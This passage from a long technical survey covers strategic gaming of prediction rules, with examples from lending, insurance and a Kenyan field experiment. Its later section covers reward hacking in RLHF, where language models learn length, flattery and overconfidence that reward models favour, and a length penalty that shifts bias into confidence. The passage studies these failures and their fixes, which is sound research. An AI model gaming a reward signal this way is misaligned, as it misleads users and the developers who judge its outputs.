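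d₁ + d₂/2 − d₁²/2 − k·d₂²/2,

so d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1/(2k). The score rises by 1 + 0.25/k and Y rises by 1, so the score overstates Y by 0.25/k.

Under the parents-only rule, the score is X₁, so people have no reason to fake X₂. They again choose d₁ = 1, which raises both the score and Y by 1. The real improvement is the same under both rules because the all-features rule also rewards X₁ indirectly, through X₂. Even a rule based on X₂ alone would lead people to raise X₁ by 1.

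The all-features rule has a mean squared error of 0.5 + (0.25/k)², compared with 1 for the parents-only rule.

| k | Overstatement, all-features | Error, all-features | Error, parents-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 6.75 | 1 |

The parents-only rule has the lower error only if k is below about 0.35, meaning that faking X₂ takes less than roughly a third of the effort of really raising X₁ by the same amount. The calculation would be the same for a model optimised against a learned score if these changes took the same effort in its case.

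In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) prove that if people's changes are uncorrelated with their original features, a linear rule's error always splits into its error on the original population and its squared error in predicting how those changes affect the target. Leaving out X₂ raises the first part from 0.5 to 1 and removes the second.

### Retraining and unequal costs

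If everyone has the same k, the decision-maker can easily correct the all-features rule. Everyone's score is too high by 0.25/k, so retraining on the new data subtracts this constant and leaves the weights unchanged. The incentives stay the same, and the error returns to 0.5 for any k. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes the general point that manipulation does not harm prediction if everyone is equally good at it. Manipulation still wastes effort, however. At k = 0.25, each person spends 0.5 on faking, as much as on real improvement, and anyone who stopped faking while others continued would fall behind.

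Differences in how easily people can fake X₂ are harder to correct. Suppose half the population cannot fake X₂ and the other half has k = 1/8. Under the all-features rule, the second group adds 4 to X₂, which raises their score by 2. After the decision-maker subtracts the average increase of 1, the score is 1 too high for people who can fake and 1 too low for those who cannot. The error is 1.5, and subtracting a different constant would not lower it.

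Retraining now also changes the weights, because faking has made X₂ noisier. If each round uses only the latest data, the weight on X₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.17. People then fake much less, so X₂ becomes more reliable and the next round raises its weight to 0.41. The swings shrink until the weight settles at 0.29. A decision-maker who knew how hard X₂ is to fake could do slightly better by choosing the weight that gives the lowest error after people respond to it.

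| Rule | Weight on X₂ | Error after responses |
|---|---|---|
| All-features, minus the average overstatement | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Where retraining settles | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Best rule that anticipates the responses | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Parents-only | 0 | 1.00 |

So X₂ is still worth using at a lower weight, even though half the population fakes it easily. If k were below about 0.09 for the people who can fake X₂, the swings would never stop.

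Björkegren and colleagues turn the idea of anticipation into an estimator. Let x be a person's natural behaviour and C the matrix of that person's costs. The best response to a linear rule with weights β is then to move from x to x + C⁻¹β. Ordinary least squares ignores this movement, but their method chooses an intercept β₀ and weights β that minimise the average of

[y − β₀ − βᵀ(x + C⁻¹β)]².

They compared the two methods in a simulation designed to make standard methods fail. The most predictive of three behaviours was also the easiest to manipulate, and people with high values of it were ten times better at manipulation. Least squares had a squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. The rule that anticipated the responses had an error of 1.94. Retraining on all past data lowered the error to 626 after one round and 4.4 after three, but took about a thousand published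 rules to approach 1.94. When the decision-maker overestimated the costs of manipulation by a factor of two and ignored interactions between behaviours, the rule that anticipated responses had an error of 10.8, so a rough estimate of the costs was much better than none, at least in this simulation.

Manipulation can even make predictions more accurate. If the people who find it easy to raise an input also tend to have a high Y, the change they make helps predict Y. For example, a demanding application form might help an employer identify able candidates because only they find it easy to complete.

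### Good incentives and causal knowledge

To encourage improvement, a decision-maker has to know which changes would raise the target. To make this precise, Miller and colleagues consider a solver that takes the joint distribution of the variables and people's cost functions, and either returns a rule f with I(f) > 0 or reports that none exists. They prove that anyone with such a solver could use it to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph.

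For instance, to find the direction of the arrow between contributions and skill, we tell the solver that skill is the target, that people can change their contributions without effort, and that changing anything else directly takes too much effort to be worthwhile. If contributions affect skill, some rule gives people an incentive to improve their skill, and the solver must return one. If skill affects contributions instead, changing contributions can't raise skill, so the solver must report failure. Repeating this test for each arrow recovers the whole graph. The proof assumes that we already know which variables have an arrow between them, and that some change to a cause always raises its effect on average.

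Observational data do not in general determine the direction of the arrows in a causal graph, so no method can solve the incentive problem from such data alone. This result resembles Richens and Everitt's theorem that low regret under many interventions requires a causal model, since both concern success in a wide range of situations. A company with one set of applicants and one set of costs does not need the whole graph. Miller and colleagues also stress that experiments or further assumptions can supply the missing knowledge.

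Knowing the causal graph is also not enough to tell whether a feature gives people a good incentive, because an effect can do so too. Miller and colleagues show this with the same chain as in the running example. A rule based only on X₂ leads to improvement if changing X₁ and X₂ together takes less effort than changing X₂ alone.

Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, examine how much improvement such a rule can bring. Let X₂ = αY + e₂, and suppose each person puts effort d₁ into raising X₁ and d₂ into faking X₂, with d₁² + d₂² ≤ 1. If the rule rewards only X₂, people choose d₁ and d₂ in the ratio α to 1. With α = 10, raising X₁ increases X₂ far more efficiently than faking does, and Y rises by 99.5% of the largest possible amount. With α = 0.1, nearly all the effort goes into faking, and Y rises by only 10% of that amount.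 Faking does more harm here than in the earlier calculation because the limit on total effort means that faking reduces the effort people put into X₁.

Yan and colleagues treat recommendation letters for doctoral applicants as effects of research ability, and suggest that applicants may find it easier to earn a better letter by doing better research than by any other route. A test that applicants can rehearse without learning anything else would create a worse incentive, even if it predicted ability equally well before they began rehearsing.

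Yan and colleagues prove that if every input is a direct or indirect cause of Y and there are no hidden confounders, the parents-only rule has the lowest error after people respond and also brings the most improvement. If the inputs include effects of Y, the most accurate rule may not be the one that brings the most improvement.

### Can people manipulate causes?

A common argument for publishing a parents-only rule is that people can raise their scores only by raising the target. This holds only if the rule uses the causes themselves, at their true causal weights, and people's actions affect the target only through those causes.

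A bank usually sees the income an applicant reports, which is an effect of actual income. Reporting a larger number does not help the applicant repay. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. People then underreported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

In the running example, suppose the decision-maker sees only a report of X₁, and inflating the report is as hard as faking X₂. A rule based on the report alone overstates Y by 1/k. A rule that averages the report and X₂ overstates it by 0.25/k through each input, or 0.5/k in total. The first rule seemed to use only a cause, but it is easier to game than the second, which also uses an effect, because it puts all its weight on one number. Checking reports against payslips or tax records makes them harder to inflate, which may help more than reclassifying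 the inputs.

Confounding may also make a regression coefficient differ from the effect of effort. In the earlier example with X = A + H + e_X and Y = X + 2H + e_Y, least squares gives X a coefficient of 1.67, but raising X by 1 raises Y by only 1 because effort does not change the hidden confounder H. If people choose the increase d in X that maximizes their gain in score minus an effort penalty of d²/2, they raise X by 1.67 under the least-squares rule. The score then rises by 2.78 and Y by 1.67, so the score overstates the gain in Y by 1.11. With the causal coefficient, both would rise by 1.

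After people respond, the least-squares rule still has a slightly lower error, 4.90 compared with 5, and it raises Y by 0.67 more. But that extra gain requires an extra 0.89 in effort from each person. If Y and effort are in the same units, the gain is not worth the extra effort.

The consequences can be worse when an action also changes hidden causes. Shavit and colleagues give an invented example of an insurer that scores drivers on whether they own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but cannot observe how defensively they drive. Safety in this example is the sum of the motorcycle licence feature and defensive driving. Buying a new car adds 1 to car ownership and 2 to defensive driving, because owners want to protect their purchase. Learning to ride a motorcycle adds 1 to the licence feature but subtracts 2 from defensive driving, because it makes people thrill-seeking.

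If the insurer rewards the licence at its true causal weight of 1, drivers get licences, their scores rise by 1 and their safety falls by 1. If it gives the same reward for car ownership instead, which has no effect on safety by itself, safety rises by 2. By the formula of Shavit and colleagues, the linear rule that improves safety most has weights in the ratio 2 : 0 : −1 for car, minivan and licence, so it penalises the licence even though having one causes drivers to be safer.

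Minivan drivers are often careful parents, so driving a minivan helps an insurer predict accidents among existing customers, but buying one to get a discount doesn't make a driver safer. When some causes are hidden, the rule that predicts best, the rule that improves outcomes most and the rule with the true causal coefficients can therefore all differ. If the insurer could observe every cause, the rule with the true coefficients would also predict best and improve outcomes most.

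### Learning from people's responses

Shavit and colleagues find the rule that improves outcomes most by treating each published rule as an experiment. The insurer first measures average safety with no incentives, then rewards one feature at a time and records the change in average safety. In the example, the changes are 2 for the car, 0 for the minivan and −1 for the licence, which are proportional to the weights of the best rule. The insurer does not need to know what actions drivers can take or which causes it has failed to observe, and it can test the rules on different groups of customers at the same time. The method assumes that effects are linear and that the costs of drivers' actions are quadratic. It also needs outcomes soon after each decision, so it suits short-term loans better than university admissions.

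*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) treats the published rules as instruments, like the random reminders in the earlier drug example. In the confounded example, X and Y are both 1.67 higher on average among people who face the least-squares rule than among people who face no rule. Dividing the difference in Y by the difference in X gives 1, the causal coefficient, whereas a regression within either group would give 1.67.

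*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* notes, however, that the rules are not valid instruments in the model of Shavit and colleagues, where actions can also change hidden causes. In the insurance example, the ratio for the motorcycle licence is −1, which is the number to use for setting rewards. The licence's own effect, if nothing else changes, is +1.

Publishing rules that ignore most of the inputs may be unacceptable in practice. In *Gaming Helps!*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) instead study a decision-maker who regularly retrains by least squares on all the data so far, as many already do. Suppose school grades and the price of the parents' car predict success at university equally well, but only grades affect it. If the university rewards expensive cars, families rent them for the campus visit. The correlation between cars and success weakens, and the next rule puts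 less weight on cars. If the university rewards grades, pupils study more and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that the weights approach the true causal ones for every input that enough people have changed. If nobody changes an input, the data may never be enough to determine its causal weight. In one of their examples, two inputs have effects of 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and the initial rule favours the first input. Everyone works on that input, so the data contain no information about the second. If the decision-maker chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, the second input's weight stays at zero forever. To fix this, they give large weights to unexplored combinations of inputs, so some people face a deliberately inaccurate rule.

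In the running example with equal costs, by contrast, retraining never removed the effect feature. The results differ because Bechavod and colleagues assume that the observed causes explain everything about the target except pure noise, and that no input carries information about this noise. In the running example, X₂ does carry such information, since it depends on e₁, so least squares keeps it because it reduces the squared error.

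Deceit also prevents this kind of learning. Cheating in an exam raises the mark without raising knowledge, and inflating a report of any other cause would likewise leave the cause itself unchanged. Bechavod and colleagues point out that the responses then look the same for causes and non-causes, since lying about either doesn't change the outcome.

### Two kinds of shift

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) study how people's responses affect accuracy, leaving aside the goal of improvement. They divide the influences on a prediction into observed causes, observed correlates and unobserved causes.

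If a rule uses only correlates of the outcome, people's responses to the rule change both P(X) and P(Y|X). Suppose 100 people pass a lender's threshold honestly, and 80 of them would repay a loan. Another 50 pass by gaming the rule, and 15 of them would repay. The repayment rate among people who pass falls from 80% to 63%. More data of the same kind will not help the lender tell the two groups apart, because they now have the same features.

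If a rule uses only observed causes, and these are independent of the unobserved ones, people's responses to the rule produce only covariate shift, as the earlier derivation implies. People may still move to parts of the input range where the lender has little data.

Their own method uses both kinds of feature. It estimates how the target depends on the causes, with people's original correlates standing in for the unobserved causes, and then chooses a rule whose predictions match the targets people will have after responding. It retrains over ten rounds, and an optional exploration term encourages people to move to poorly understood regions. They tested it on data about card fraud and spam, with these accuracies in per cent:

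| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.7 | 75.4 |
| Repeated retraining | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Anticipating responses but not their effect on the target | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Anticipating both | 86.6 | 92.4 |
| Anticipating both, with exploration | 87.8 | 92.7 |

Models repeatedly retrained on the causes alone also became more accurate over the rounds, but improved much less than the full method. When Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately labelled some causes as correlates and vice versa, accuracy declined slowly, and much less sharply than when they discarded the same features.

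The people, their responses and the new targets were all simulated, with the targets generated by a model fitted to the original data. In the spam test, Horowitz and Rosenfeld also altered one cause so that it helped within its usual range and did harm beyond it. The method that ignored effects on the target relied on this feature and turned 7.2% of cases from positive to negative. The results show that features like this can matter, but not how common they are.

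More accurate rules sometimes left the people they scored worse off. In the card-fraud test, the most accurate method brought 12% more people into the positive class, but users' average benefit minus their costs was −0.65, compared with +0.25 under standard training. The method gained accuracy partly by inducing people to make high-cost changes.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their estimator with a smartphone app they built for 1,557 adults in Nairobi. The app recorded how people used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. It imitated the lending apps common in Kenya, which compute credit scores from such records. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash rewards instead.

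They first recorded behaviour without incentives and used it to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. Predictions from three behaviours explained about 2% of the variation in income and under 1% in intelligence test scores, but 62% in an index of overall phone activity.

To measure how hard each behaviour was to manipulate, the app then offered random rewards for single behaviours, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Each cent of reward raised the number of texts by about 25 a week, but the number of people called during working hours by only 0.5. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple measures, such as average call length, were easier than complex ones, such as the variability of call length. A person at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as one at the 10th, and manipulation harms prediction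 when people differ in this way.

In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some faced a standard rule from lasso regression, and others faced a strategy-robust rule that accounted for how hard the inputs were to manipulate. The researchers also varied how much people knew about the rule. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports that full disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and that of the strategy-robust rules by 9.3%. The loss from disclosure was 59% smaller under the robust rules, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points, so the reduction is clear but its size is uncertain.

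The experiment was a demanding test of manipulation, because the researchers told participants how to change their behaviour and paid them for success. It did not compare the robust rules with a parents-only rule, and could hardly have done so, because sending texts does little to cause a high income. Björkegren and colleagues explicitly exclude behaviours that affect the target from their model. They criticise the practice of restricting a rule to supposedly stable features, because it treats some behaviours as impossible to manipulate and the rest as effortless to manipulate, when most lie in between. Their results support lower weights for inputs that are easy to fake, whatever their causal role.

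### Recourse

People who receive an unfavourable decision may want to know how they could change it. Shavit and colleagues cite arguments that people should have recourse, meaning the ability to get a better prediction by changing features within their control. Good advice has to account for what else the change will affect, and it should still be worth following if the decision-maker later changes the rule.

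In the running example, suppose an applicant needs one more point under the all-features rule. Raising X₁ by 1 is enough, because X₂ rises with it. If we treated the inputs as separate, we would count only X₁'s own weight of 0.5 and conclude that the applicant had to raise it by 2. Yan and colleagues model such actions as soft interventions because hard interventions on both inputs would hide the gain through X₂.

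The applicant could instead fake a 2-unit increase in X₂. For someone with k = 1/8, this costs 0.25, half as much as really raising X₁ by 1. If the decision-maker then retrains and the weight on X₂ settles at 0.29, as in the earlier example, the fake increase adds only 0.59 points to the score. The real change still adds a full point, because it raises both X₁ and X₂ by 1 and their weights still add up to 1. It would also add a full point if the decision-maker switched to the parents-only rule.

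The Markov blanket result in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, described earlier, gives a more general reason to recommend that people change causes. If the inputs include the whole blanket, a predictor that was accurate before people followed this advice can stay accurate afterwards.

With a hidden confounder, even advice to change a true cause can lose value. Under the least-squares rule with a coefficient of 1.67, raising X by 0.6 adds one point to the score. If the lender later discovers the causal coefficient and adopts it, the same change adds only 0.6 points. The applicant did improve, but by less than the original score indicated.

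## Reward models and predictors of language-model behaviour

Developers of language models create their own version of the gaming problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a model to raise its score from a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a human rater would prefer. If the reward model gives weight to length, lists or flattery, training will produce more of them, whether or not they make the answers better.

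### How training exploits a reward model

Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt x. The reward model r gives each answer a number, and the usual Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Developers fit r to the recorded choices and then train the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

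The second term penalises distance from the original model π_ref. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Suppose r = q + 0.5l, where q is an answer's quality and l its length. In the original model's answers, the two are independent and normally distributed, with variance 0.1 for quality and 1 for length. The ideal solution raises the average of each by its variance times its weight, divided by β. With β = 0.5, quality rises by 0.2 and length by 1. Length rises five times as much as quality, despite having half the weight, because its variance is ten times as large. Variance plays the same role here as the ease of faking did for loan applicants.

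Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how much reward models rely on such features. They used a language model to rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer. They then had it undo each change in a second rewrite, so that both answers in a pair contained traces of rewriting. On average, the added features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward model's preferences. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters in more than half of the pairs.

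*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links such failures to causal misidentification, in which a model is accurate on its training distribution but has not learned the causal structure behind it. Several research groups have therefore tried to make reward models depend on the causes of quality.

### Training pairs that change one attribute

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide an answer's properties into causal attributes C, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes S, such as length and formatting. They assume that true quality R* is independent of S given C and the question, and that this relation would stay the same with different raters or answer generators, while correlations with S might change. If so, C contains the parents of R*, and a reward model based on C should be as stable as any other parents-only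 predictor.

Nobody can list every spurious attribute, so their method, Crome, starts from the causal ones:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing the rest as little as possible. The better version counts as preferred.
3. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
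4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and adds them to the original data.

The ties are meant to correct a side effect of the rewriting. Adding a missing fact to an answer about vaccines also makes it longer, so the pair could teach the reward model to prefer length. If the question is about football, neither answer is any use, and the tie teaches the model to ignore the difference in length. If Δ is the difference in reward, a preference pair contributes −log σ(Δ) to the training loss. A tie contributes

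−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, the error in the learned weights grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones. The vaccine example violates the second assumption, so the theorem does not cover the problem that the ties address.

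The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. All three reward models started from the language model Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
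| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Crome also did better than the other two on 21 of 23 kinds of change that leave an answer's meaning intact, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. Some of its advantage may come from knowledge encoded in Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that wrote the new answers. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

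In a best-of-N test, Srivastava and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the answers selected by Crome and the standard reward model. With N = 4, Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With N = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its advantage stayed about the same under stronger selection. Its lead in percentage points grew because there were fewer ties. Choosing the best of 32 answers is still a much milder test than full reinforcement learning.

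### Penalties for dependence on a spurious attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a named spurious attribute Z and aim for counterfactual invariance, under which changing Z alone would not change the reward. Like Veitch and colleagues, they enforce a testable consequence of invariance, which in their causal graph is that the reward is independent of Z. For length, they sort answers into M bins and minimise

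−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD(P_m, P_m′).

y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected answers, and P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest gap between a function's average values under two distributions, taken over a class of functions. A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

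To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20% probability. They trained a language model against each reward model and generated 50 answers to every test prompt. With the standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The overall penalty lowered this to 62.6%, and the separate penalties to 19.8%.

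The causal structure of the data may explain the difference. Judging an answer is normally a causal task, but here the researchers added the phrase according to the label, so the phrase became an effect of the label. As in the earlier example of film genres, even a perfect reward model would give higher rewards to answers with the phrase, because most of them are correct. Only the overall penalty discourages this harmless dependence.

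Neither version was always better. On film reviews in which positive sentiment was correlated with one topic, such as acting, the separate penalties reduced the bias most but made the model less accurate than standard training. The overall penalty left more bias but raised accuracy.

Crome requires a list of the features that should affect the reward, while the penalty requires a list of features to ignore. Some later methods try to rely less on such lists. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's biases, adds the suspected biases to rejected answers and trains the reward model to keep rejecting them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports rewards that are less sensitive to length and flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language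 Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead strengthens the link between the prompt and the reward by scoring how well an answer matches the prompt's intent. This raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% for a 9B model.

Removing a bias directly from a reward model's internal activations has given inconsistent results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the direction that represents agreement with the user. It measured how often a user's wrong suggestion led a reward model to prefer the wrong answer when it would otherwise have preferred the right one. This rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model and benchmark, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another.

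### When removing one bias strengthens another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can shift from one spurious feature to another. Suppose the reward is r = q + 0.5l + 0.5c, where l is length and c is how confident an answer sounds. Length and confidence both have variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because hedging makes answers longer. With β = 0.5, training raises both by 0.5. If developers remove the weight on length, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1 compared with the original model, because the weight on length no longer limits its rise.

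Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark stayed the same, so that benchmark did not reveal the decline.

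They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or does harm, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every answer. The proof fixes the reward model, the correction and the test answers, and varies only the original language model. In the example, if length and confidence were uncorrelated in the original model's answers, removing the weight on length would not affect confidence.

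High accuracy on RewardBench is not enough to show that a causal method has removed a bias. Developers also need to optimise against the corrected reward model and measure other features of the resulting answers, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported enough evidence to confirm success.

They also retested an earlier method for removing length bias on five reward models. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but it rose among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation among those answers is the one to check.

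### The limit set by the recorded label

Suppose raters judge answers by q + 0.5l, where q is quality and l is length, but developers care only about q. An experiment that randomly lengthened some answers would show that length makes raters more likely to choose an answer. Length is then a causal parent of the recorded label, and a parents-only predictor should use it. The predictor would predict the raters' choices correctly but still reward padding. Collecting more choices from the same raters would only make its estimate of their preference more precise.

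Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence suggesting that this problem is common. Raters tend to choose longer answers and ones that match the user's beliefs. They also mark down answers that express uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors when an answer sounds assertive.

Wang and colleagues include an arrow from the spurious attribute to the human label in their causal graph. Their penalty therefore deliberately removes a cause of the label, because the developers have decided that it should not count. They add in a footnote that "true" causality refers to what the user believes to be true. Crome similarly uses a language model's list of causal attributes to determine what should count, which the preference data alone cannot determine.

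A reward model's excess weight on a feature is thus the difference between the model's weight and the raters', plus the difference between the raters' weight and the one developers want. Better causal learning can remove only the first difference. That difference was small in the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, where the reward models chose answers with lists about as often as raters did. Raters had shown a similar preference in the training data, choosing the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none.

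Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the answer with the added feature was always the rejected one. Disagreement with raters fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They call these increases overcorrection, which is right if the aim is to match the raters, but a developer who wants less flattery than raters reward might consider the flattery result an improvement.

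A longer answer may contain more information, so removing all weight on length would not solve the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two ways of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. Better labels would help more. For instance, raters who have to check each factual claim would have less reason to rely on an answer's length or tone.

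### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Causal features can also help predict a language model's behaviour. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a model's answer to a question is correct from the model's internal activations. This setting has an advantage over hospital or loan data, because researchers can intervene on any activation and the network's weights stay the same when the questions change.

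Their five tasks include checking whether a price lies within a range, identifying which person a sentence refers to, recalling facts and answering multiple-choice questions. The main model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To create a shift, they changed details that should not matter, such as the currency sign, the spelling or the language of the names, and kept the changes that clearly lowered the model's accuracy.

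Finding the internal causes starts with a simple causal model of how the network might solve the task. For the price task, one variable could record whether the price is above the lower limit. A method called distributed alignment search then looks for the part of the network's activations that carries this variable. It runs the network on two questions and replaces that part of the first question's activations with the corresponding part from the second:

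r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_first + QᵀQ r_second.

The matrix Q selects the part to replace, and training adjusts Q until the network gives the answers that the simple causal model predicts. For example, suppose the first question asks whether 6 lies between 4 and 8, and the second asks the same about 3. Replacing the result of the first question's lower-limit check with the second's should change the first answer from yes to no.

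Huang and colleagues propose two ways to use these variables:

- **Counterfactual simulation** transplants the variable's value from a new question into several old questions whose answers the researchers have checked. The more reliably the network then gives the answers that the causal model predicts, the more likely the new answer is to be correct.
- **Value probing** trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the activations. If the classifier is unsure of the value for a new question, the method predicts a mistake.

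They compare these with the probability the network gives its own answer, and with probes, which are classifiers trained on activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for one shift in each task, and guessing would score an AUC of 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe, last word-piece of prompt | Probe, causal variables | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
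|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| People: names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts: different examples in prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Unlearned *Harry Potter* facts: rephrased prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

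Counterfactual simulation performed best under eight of the ten distribution shifts tested, with an average AUC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On familiar questions the methods performed more similarly, and an ordinary probe on the last part of the prompt beat counterfactual simulation in three of the five tasks.

The results support the idea that features which cause a model's answers stay informative when irrelevant details change. But using causal variables was not enough by itself, since in the last two rows of the table a probe on them did worse than the network's own confidence. Huang and colleagues also found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were weak predictors of whether it was correct, perhaps because the network computes them equally well when it later makes a mistake.

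These variables cause the network's answer, but whether the answer is correct also depends on the facts. If the network misreads a price and reasons consistently from the wrong number, its answer still follows from the internal variable, and counterfactual simulation may rate it as reliable. The experiment therefore does not test the minimax theorem, which concerns predictors that use all the causes of their target. The method also needs a reasonable causal model of the task in advance. For multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra, Huang and colleagues could model only the shared format, and the method improved only slightly on the network's own confidence.
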